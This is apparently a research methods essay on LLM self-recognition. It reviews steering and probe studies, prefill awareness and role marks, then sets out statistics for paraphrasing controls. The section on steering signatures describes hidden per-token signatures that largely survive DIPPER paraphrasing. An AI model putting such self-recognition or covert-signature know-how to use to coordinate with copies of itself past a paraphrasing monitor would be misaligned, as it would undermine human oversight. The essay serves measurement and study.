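Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in Llama3-8b-Instruct's activations that controlled the model's claims of authorship far better than perplexity predicted them. A direction is a pattern of changes across many activations. To find it, they took 290 pairs of texts, each with one written by the model and one by a human, that the model had classified correctly. They subtracted the model's average activations on the human texts from its average activations on its own texts. They also removed components linked to answering "A" or "B", to answering "yes" or "no", and to words such as "I" and "she".

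They then steered the model by adding multiples of this direction to its activations. At the right strength and layer, this made the model claim authorship of every text it was shown. Subtracting the direction made it deny authorship of every text. Removing the direction altogether cut its authorship claims by 50–60% but had no effect on two unrelated tasks.

The researchers also tried adding the direction only while the model read the candidate text, not while it answered. This changed which text the model claimed as its own, even in paired tests where the answer was "1" or "2". The direction can therefore affect how the model reads a text as well as which answer it gives.

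The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or highly technical. A paraphraser that makes a text friendlier might therefore make the model more likely to identify it as its own, while one that makes it more formal might make this less likely.

It is less certain how much the model relies on this direction when nobody is manipulating it. On the continuations, how strongly the model's own text activated the direction had a correlation of only 0.11 with how likely the model was to claim that text. Removing the direction while the model was reading reduced its confidence in the correct answer in 53–58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. The direction controls the model's claims well, but it probably captures only some of the features the model uses.

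#### A natural signal in the activations

Ardoin and colleagues measured how much information about a text's source the activations contain. They had four small models summarise 8,192 BBC articles in one or two sentences, then trained a linear probe for each model to separate its summaries from human-written ones. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations. The table compares the probes' AUROC with that of perplexity, both with and without the original prompt, which contained the article.

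| Model | Probe, with prompt | Probe, no prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100% | 99.99% | 99.71% | 32.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.99% | 99.16% | 99.19% | 47.86% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.96% | 99.03% | 99.43% | 47.49% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.82% | 98.58% | 97.07% | 52.27% |

Without the article in the prompt, perplexity was useless for the Llama models, probably because a short summary consists largely of names and events that are hard to predict unless the model has just read about them. For Ministral, human summaries were usually more predictable, possibly because it had seen BBC text in training. Rewriting controls that measure perplexity should therefore include the original prompt, both before and after rewriting.

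When the researchers removed capitals and punctuation and kept only summaries of similar length, the probe's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, so it did not depend on these obvious surface cues. But it may not detect a model's own text specifically. The probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's summaries had mostly learnt to tell machine text from human text, since it was right 98.0% of the time when the machine summaries came from that model and 98.7% when they came from Ministral. Ministral's probe was more specific, and its accuracy fell from 99.9% to between 77% and 81% on text from the Llama models.

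A probe, like any trained source classifier, shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Near-perfect probes are therefore compatible with the poor answers Bai and colleagues got when they asked models directly. The researchers did not paraphrase these summaries either. If a third model reworded both the human and machine summaries, a probe that separates human from machine text would probably label many of the human ones as machine-written.

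#### Signatures added by steering

Ardoin and colleagues used an artificial signal in their paraphrasing tests. They steered two copies of a model with different random directions at every token, which gave each copy's text a hidden signature. They tried to tell from an unsteered model's activations which copy had written a text. One method used a small neural network trained on examples. The other needed no training and measured how closely the activations lined up with each random direction.

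They paraphrased with DIPPER, at one of the strongest settings its developers propose. Chance is 50%, and the last column gives retention corrected for chance.

| Method | Judged from | Original | Paraphrased | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Whole text | 99.1% | 89.3% | 80% |
| Trained network | Single tokens | 90.5% | 80.0% | 74% |
| Alignment with the directions | Whole text | 84.6% | 77.8% | 80% |
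| Alignment with the directions | Single tokens | 62.9% | 58.6% | 67% |

The signature probably survived because steering had influenced every token, which spread the evidence over the whole text, and the result for each text was a majority vote over its tokens. It is unclear whether the signature lay in the wording or the content. Steering may have slightly changed both, although the researchers could not identify any obvious artefacts in the steered text.

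The 80% figure cannot be used to estimate how much of a model's natural style survives paraphrasing, because the experimenters added the signature deliberately and chose its strength to make it detectable. Nobody designs a model's ordinary habits to be recoverable, and a paraphraser may remove them more or less easily than it removes the signature.

#### Why paraphrasing the human texts lowered performance

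Ardoin and colleagues used a detector to tell steered machine text from human text. It did slightly worse when DIPPER reworded the human texts as well. The reworded human texts contain machine phrasing, which can produce activations like those the detector associates with the steered model. The researchers call this spoofing.

Paraphrasing the human texts had little effect on a conventional watermark. This kind of watermark makes a model use tokens from a secret list more often, and DIPPER should not favour the same tokens. Paraphrasing human text therefore harms a method only if the paraphraser adds something that the method uses as evidence.

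Performance can also fall because machine text loses its own signal. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, the average Fast-DetectGPT score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for machine text, but only from −0.24 to −1.68 for human text. The gap therefore shrank from 4.80 to 1.18 mainly because the machine text had changed. In a self-recognition test, experimenters can separate the two causes by reporting how often the model identifies texts from each source as its own. A lower rate for its own texts after paraphrasing means they have lost a cue, while a higher rate for other texts means the paraphraser has probably added one.

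### The match with what the model would have said

A recogniser could also compare a text with the answer it would have given. The clearest evidence that models make such comparisons comes from prefilled replies. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer a question and then report whether somebody else had written the beginning of its answer. When they asked it to think of any food and prefilled its answer with "haggis", it usually reported the prefill.

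To find out how, the researchers changed the model's memory of the question. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them later. After the model had answered, the researchers replaced the stored results for "think of a food" with those for "describe haggis". The model then said that its answer had not been prefilled. In the five subject areas in this test, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was originally between 0.56 and 0.99, and the swap reduced it to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas, the reverse swap made the model say that its own answers had been prefilled, though in some areas this worked only when the researchers timed the swap correctly.

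The model therefore seems to compare the topic it intended with the topic of the answer. This comparison does not use the mechanism behind the entropy effect. When the researchers applied only the part of the change along the directions for entropy and surprise, the verdict stayed the same, while the rest of the change reproduced the full effect. They suggest this could explain why perplexity can influence which text a model prefers but barely predicts which text it claims as its own.

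A faithful paraphrase keeps the topic, so it should leave this comparison intact. This is also a prediction, because the study did not test paraphrases. The study also covers only explicit reports from a single older model. Even if the comparison survives, it may not help much in a typical self-recognition test. Two answers about whether to close a library share a topic, so the recogniser would have to compare finer details, such as the reasons it would have given. It also usually receives the texts in a new conversation, with no stored intention, so it would have to work out its likely answer again from the prompt.

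Lindsey described these two routes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*: consulting a stored intention and working out the answer afresh. He forced Claude models to reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. They usually said it was an accident. When he added activations representing bread before the forced reply, they more often said they had meant the word. Adding them afterwards had no such effect. This suggests that the models consulted an earlier intention. However, the effect was strong only in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable. Forcing the reply "loaf" after adding the activations for bread would show whether the match depends on meaning or on the exact word.

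Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test of rewording, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, and got a different result. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie versus blockbuster games, and kept the questions each model answered consistently. They then inserted text into the model's own turn and measured whether the model said the text was not its own and, separately, whether it went back to its usual preference.

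Anthropic's models became much more likely to say that inserted reasoning was not theirs when a different model had reworded it. The rewording had little consistent effect on whether models returned to their usual preference, which depended mostly on whether the inserted text argued against that preference. Wording therefore mattered most for explicit reports in this study, whereas the haggis experiment suggests that content matters.

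The two results are compatible. Asvin G. and Lindsey used opening words that Llama had written for the more specific question, so style provided little evidence and topic was the best cue available. Wang and colleagues varied the style, and the models responded to it. Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four better-performing models detected inserted text more easily when it opposed their preference, so content had some influence too. A recogniser may use whichever cue distinguishes the texts. If so, it could rely on wording in the baseline and switch to content after two-sided rewriting.

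### The role in which the text appears

Chat models read a conversation as a series of messages, each marked with its source, such as the user or the assistant. A model could treat a text as its own simply because it appears in an assistant message.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) placed identical texts in each of the three roles and compared the activations. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. When asked who had written each message, seven of these 13 models answered "you" more often for the assistant message than for the others. None of the other 12 models did. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for the assistant message and at most 0.07 for the others.

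The mark also affected the answers. Editing a few directions per layer in six of the seven models made an assistant message look internally like a user message, and the rate of "you" answers fell to 0.07 or less in all six. The opposite edit made the models claim user messages as their own, though this effect varied widely in size.

The mark can appear in text the model did not write. It tracks which speaker the conversation assigns to the text, so the model cannot use it to identify who composed the words. The mark also appeared in texts that shared no wording with those the researchers had used to find it. Rewording a message should therefore leave the mark in place, although Li and colleagues did not test paraphrases.

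One version of the recognition test, which St. Amand and colleagues used alongside the standard one, shows candidate texts as the model's own earlier replies. Placing the texts in the assistant role could lead the recogniser to claim both its own text and the competitor's, before and after rewriting. A high rate of claims that survives paraphrasing would then not be evidence that the model recognises its own content. The role may also change how strong the other signals are. At one stage of training, a model that Asvin G. and Lindsey tested had lower entropy on its own text only when that text appeared in an assistant message.

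The baseline and the paraphrased test need the same roles and the same formatting around each message. When Li and colleagues removed an empty reasoning block that Qwen3.8-27B's template normally adds to assistant messages, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. If an experimenter's software added that block to the originals but not to the paraphrases, the paraphrasing would appear to have caused a similar drop in recognition.

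## Calculating the result and deciding between content and form

In an invented experiment, a recogniser and one competitor each answer the same 600 prompts, and a third model rewords both answers. The recogniser then tries to identify its own answer, first in the original pairs and then in the reworded ones, seeing each pair in both orders. A pair counts as correct if the average probability the recogniser gives its own answer over the two orders is above 50%. It is right on 432 of the original pairs (72%) and 348 of the reworded ones (58%).

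This scoring rule gives every pair a result. Mahbub and Feng instead dropped any decision that changed with the order, and acknowledge that this left each judge with a somewhat different set of pairs. Dropping pairs could bias a before-and-after comparison. If rewriting makes the recogniser less certain, more of the difficult pairs will drop out of the second score, and the fall in the score will look smaller than it was.

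### The margin of error

Chance-corrected retention, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives rewriting, is (58 − 50) / (72 − 50) = 8 / 22, or 36%.

Another 600 pairs of the same kind would give slightly different figures, so each figure needs a margin of error. The calculation starts with the standard error, which is the typical distance between a score from a sample of this size and the score that an unlimited number of pairs would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies standard statistics to tests of language models. For scores that are either right or wrong, the formula is

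standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*] = √(0.58 × 0.42 / 600) = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 54% to 62%. If the experimenter repeated the study many times with new pairs, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the recogniser's true accuracy. The whole interval lies above 50%, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the score. A recogniser guessing at random would score this far from 50%, in either direction, in about one in 10,000 experiments.

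Retention is much less certain than accuracy because it divides one uncertain number by another. Its 95% interval runs from about 19% to 54%. The easiest way to calculate this interval is bootstrapping, in which a computer draws 600 pairs at random from the original 600, allowing repeats and keeping each pair's two results together, and recalculates retention. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the retention values form the interval. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, but a ratio like this one is a good reason to use it.

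### Testing the change pair by pair

The two scores come from the same pairs, so the experimenter can look at what happened to each pair.

| | Right after rewriting | Wrong after rewriting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before rewriting | 282 | 150 | 432 |
| Wrong before rewriting | 66 | 102 | 168 |
| Total | 348 | 252 | 600 |

McNemar's test uses only the 216 pairs whose result changed. If rewriting made no difference to accuracy, about as many pairs would change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, or 108 each way. In fact, the recogniser lost 150 and gained 66. The test statistic is

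χ² = (lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (150 − 66)² / (150 + 66) = 7,056 / 216 = 32.7.

If rewriting had no effect, this number would exceed 3.84 in 5% of experiments and reach 32.7 in fewer than one in ten million. Rewriting therefore lowered accuracy. If fewer than about 25 pairs change, an exact binomial test is safer, because the χ² approximation becomes unreliable.

The test shows that accuracy fell but not by how much. The fall is 14 points, and Miller's formula for paired differences gives a margin of error of 4.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 19 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of pairs would widen the margin to 5.3 points, and the experimenter would need about 185 more pairs to bring it back down to 4.7.

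Some pairs would change even without a real effect, since a nearly undecided recogniser can easily switch. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures this kind of noise with a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model, so any difference between them must be noise. For a rewriting control, the experimenter could have the paraphraser reword all the texts twice and compare the recogniser's results on the two versions. If about 60 pairs changed in each direction, most of the 66 gains in the table would probably be noise too.

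### Pairs that are not independent

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the recogniser had written only 100 texts and the experimenter had paired each with texts from six competitors. That also makes 600 pairs, but an unusually recognisable text would appear in six of them. If results for pairs that share a text had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 1.6 times as large, and the interval around 58% would widen to about 52–64%.

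Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this overlap. On three benchmarks with related questions, they were between 1.1 and 3 times as large as the ordinary ones. Using several paraphrases of one text creates the same problem. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings and treated each question, rather than each wording, as an independent unit. Three paraphrases of each of 600 pairs therefore give 1,800 results but only 600 independent units.

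### Why a null result needs more data

Suppose the recogniser had instead scored 51% on the reworded pairs, or 306 out of 600. The 95% interval would run from 47% to 55%. That range includes both chance (50%) and weak recognition (54%, for example), so the experimenter could not tell whether any recognition remained.

Power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 600 pairs, a recogniser whose true accuracy is 54% would produce a significant result only about half the time. To raise that to 80%, the usual target, the number of pairs has to be about

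*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.04² = 1,225.

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of a right-or-wrong score when accuracy is near 50%, and the 0.04 is the gap between 54% and 50%. Because the gap is squared, halving it quadruples the number of pairs needed, so detecting 52% would take about 4,900.

Besides collecting more pairs, researchers can gain precision by reducing the noise that comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Miller suggests asking repeatedly or using the probabilities behind the answers. He advises against setting the temperature to zero for this purpose because, although this removes the variation between answers, it also turns a slight preference into a definite answer. In one of his examples, this triples the minimum variance. Counting each pair as right or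 wrong has a similar drawback, since it treats a probability of 51% like one of 99%. The average probability is therefore a useful second measure.

### Testing whether recognition has vanished

No test can show that accuracy is exactly 50%. *Making 'null effects' informative* makes this point about differences between groups in general. An equivalence test checks whether accuracy is close enough to 50% that the difference doesn't matter. The experimenter has to define "close enough" with two bounds, such as 46% and 54%, before seeing the results.

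*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the two one-sided tests procedure. The experimenter uses one test to try to reject an accuracy of 54% or higher, and another to try to reject an accuracy of 46% or lower. If both are rejected, the experimenter can treat accuracy as equivalent to chance. A simpler way to reach the same decision is to check whether the whole 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, lies between 46% and 54%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% risk of error at one end of the interval.

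Combining this with the ordinary test against 50% gives four possible conclusions.

| Correct answers | Accuracy | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 348 of 600 | 58.0% | 54.7–61.3% | 54.1–61.9% | Some recognition remains |
| 306 of 600 | 51.0% | 47.6–54.4% | 47.0–55.0% | Undecided |
| 683 of 1,340 | 51.0% | 48.7–53.2% | 48.3–53.6% | Equivalent to chance |
| 2,600 of 5,000 | 52.0% | 50.8–53.2% | 50.6–53.4% | Above chance, but too little to matter |

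The second and third results have the same accuracy but lead to different conclusions because one experiment was larger. Using Lakens's formula, adapted to this case, an experiment needs about 1,340 pairs for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when true accuracy is exactly 50%, slightly more than the 1,225 needed to detect an accuracy of 54%.

Testing only the upper bound, which Lakens also allows when only a large positive effect would matter, would be a mistake here. A recogniser that scored 35% would pass, even though that score suggests it can tell the texts apart but attributes them wrongly.

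Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, say that there is no universal rule for choosing the bounds, but that researchers should state and justify them. Some fields have an outside standard, such as the threshold of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale used in studies of lower back pain, which is the difference at which patients say they feel slightly better. Self-recognition has no such standard, so the baseline is a sensible guide. With a baseline of 72%, an upper bound of 54% would allow 18% of the above-chance accuracy to remain. With a baseline of 58%, the same bound would allow half of it to remain, which would be a poor definition of "vanished".

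### Why one paraphraser is not enough

The interval of 54–62% applies to new pairs reworded by the same paraphraser under the same instruction. It does not cover other paraphrasers, because the experiment sampled only one, and adding more pairs would not change that.

Suppose three other paraphrasers reword the same 600 pairs, and the four accuracies are 58%, 51%, 66% and 55%. The average is 57.5%. If these four were a random sample of paraphrasers, the 95% interval for the average paraphraser would run from about 47% to 68%. The interval is wide because there are only four paraphrasers and their results differ, so adding pairs would hardly narrow it. The experimenter can report each paraphraser's result, but cannot claim that recognition generally survives paraphrasing.

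A mixed-effects model fitted to all the results can estimate the average effect of rewriting while allowing for differences between paraphrasers and in how easy the pairs are. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) presents such a model as a generalisation of Miller's paired and clustered methods. It cautions that a simple version assumes the same degree of similarity within every group, and suggests checking the result against clustered standard errors.

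The statistical model also has to let the effect of rewriting differ between paraphrasers, or the estimate could look more precise than it is. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* illustrates this problem with ten judges. Its first analysis found a self-preference of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.23. The estimate fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. With all ten judges included, self-preference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis let its strength differ between judges.

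Testing many models and paraphrasers also produces false positives. Ten recognisers and three paraphrasers give 30 tests, of which an average of 1.5 would be significant at the 5% level even if no recogniser could do the task. Holm's correction compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can apply this correction to every comparison, including those that researchers might leave out of their report.

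### What each outcome means

The table applies when the baseline was clearly above chance, a third model reworded both texts, and the rewrites passed their content checks. "Falls to chance" means the result passed an equivalence test.

| Outcome | Readings it allows | Reading it excludes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition falls to chance, but a source classifier still succeeds | The recogniser relied on the removed wording, or the unfamiliar style stopped it from using other cues | Rewriting removed all evidence of the source | Train a classifier on lists of each text's claims, to see whether the remaining evidence is in the content |
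| Recognition and the classifier both fall to chance | The texts differed mainly in form, the paraphraser dropped distinctive content, or the classifier was too weak | The recogniser overlooked cues that this classifier could use | Train a stronger classifier on more texts, and repeat the experiment with essays or advice, which allow more varied content |
| Recognition persists | The recogniser uses content, leftover wording or layout, or it picks the text it finds better or agrees with | The recogniser needs the wording that was removed | Use quality-matched pairs, and compare pairs with high and low overlap |
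| Recognition rises | Rewriting removed a misleading cue, or treated the two sources unequally | The removed form was the only basis for recognition | Compare length, quality and amount of change by source, then try another paraphraser |
| Recognition follows the paraphraser | The recogniser responds to its own rewriting style, or to any style like its own | Its answers depend only on who wrote the original | Run the crossed design with several unrelated paraphrasers |

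The first outcome is plausible even when only evidence from content survives. In the study of labels described above, ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same 200 ready-made sentences, so they could not differ in wording. A simple classifier still identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The judges showed no general preference for their own selections, although the researchers did not ask them to identify these.

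The fourth outcome differs from the rise that Mahbub and Feng observed, because they reworded only the competitor's answer. The fifth outcome is easy to miss in a paired test, so the experimenter should run individual tests too.

The invented experiment falls between the first outcome and the third. Accuracy fell by 14 points but stayed 8 points above 50%, so the recogniser relied partly, but not completely, on what the paraphraser changed. The remaining 8 points could come from content or from leftover phrases. To check, the experimenter could split the pairs into the 300 with the most overlap and the 300 with the least. If accuracy were 64% in the first half and 52% in the second, leftover wording would be the more likely explanation. The margin of error on a difference between the halves is about 8 points, so this check would miss a small effect.

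### Why a fall does not give form a percentage share

In this experiment, 14 of the 22 above-chance points disappeared. This would mean that recognition was 64% form and 36% content only if form and content contributed separately and their contributions added up. The table shows three recognisers that all score 72% on the original texts. In the "form only" condition, the two texts have the same content and differ only in each model's wording.

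| Recogniser | Content only | Form only | Fall without form | Fall without content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can use either cue | 70% | 70% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Needs both cues together | 50% | 50% | 22 points | 22 points |
| Relies mostly on form | 58% | 70% | 14 points | 2 points |

For the first recogniser, the two falls add up to only 4 of the 22 points, because each cue can replace the other. For the second, they add up to 44 points, twice the total. This recogniser might, for example, respond to a favourite phrase only when it introduces a favourite argument. The third matches the invented experiment. Removing form first lowers its accuracy by 14 points, or 64% of its above-chance accuracy. If the experimenter removes content first, removing form then lowers accuracy by 20 points, or 91%, and neither order is more correct.

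The percentages also depend on the scale. If accuracy fell from 95% to 80%, retention would be 67% on the accuracy scale. Signal detection theory instead uses the distance *X* between a recogniser's average scores for its own texts and for others', where accuracy = Φ(*X* / √2). That distance would fall from 2.33 to 1.19, so retention would be 51%.

Mahbub and Feng suggest that a recogniser may also switch from using style to using shared belief after rewriting. Accuracy on reworded texts would then show how well the recogniser can use content when it can't rely on style, but it may have made little use of content in the originals.

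Besides removing cues, rewriting can put the text in a style that the recogniser has rarely seen. When Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B write and read text in different personas, its predictions were most certain for text in its default assistant persona. They were slightly less certain when it wrote and read in another persona, and less certain again when the two personas differed. The researchers suggest that both the probability of a text and its familiarity from training contribute to this certainty. A recogniser might therefore do worse on paraphrases because it processes unfamiliar text less well, even if it never used the lost wording to recognise its own text.

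Asking the recogniser other questions about the same texts, such as which of two answers mentions a particular fact, can help explain the fall in recognition. If its accuracy on these questions also falls after rewriting, some of the fall in recognition may be unrelated to authorship. If its accuracy stays level, the loss of authorship cues becomes a better explanation. Either way, it is safer to report that recognition fell by 14 points when this paraphraser changed these features than to attribute a share of recognition to form.

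### What to report

St. Amand and colleagues published their prompts, exact model identifiers, texts and results. They expect that anyone who generated new texts would get similar but not identical figures, partly because some of the models are no longer available from their original providers. A report of a rewriting control should disclose:

- the exact version of the recogniser, every source model and every paraphraser, with the dates of use and the temperature settings;
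- whether the recogniser reasoned before answering, since Kaplan found that one model's answers hid a change in behaviour with reasoning switched on and revealed it with reasoning switched off;
- the full prompts for writing, rewriting and recognition, including whether the recogniser saw the original task and in which role the texts appeared;
- how the experimenters handled the order of the texts, ties and refusals;
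- the number of pairs they started with, the number they dropped at each check, and how many of the rejected rewrites came from each source;
- overlap, length change and content scores for each source, with the worst cases as well as the averages;
- the number of pairs in all four cells of the before-and-after table, so that readers can repeat McNemar's test;
- accuracy before and after rewriting, the change and the retention, each with an interval, and the number of independent prompts behind them;
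- the planned sample size and the equivalence bounds, with the reasons for them and the date on which the experimenters fixed them;
- the type of source classifier, its training data, and its accuracy on the same pairs before and after rewriting;
- results for each paraphraser and each competitor separately, including any one-sided conditions;
- the results of any controls for quality and agreement;
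- every comparison the experimenters ran, with any correction for multiple tests;
- the original texts, the rewrites and the recogniser's raw answers or probabilities.
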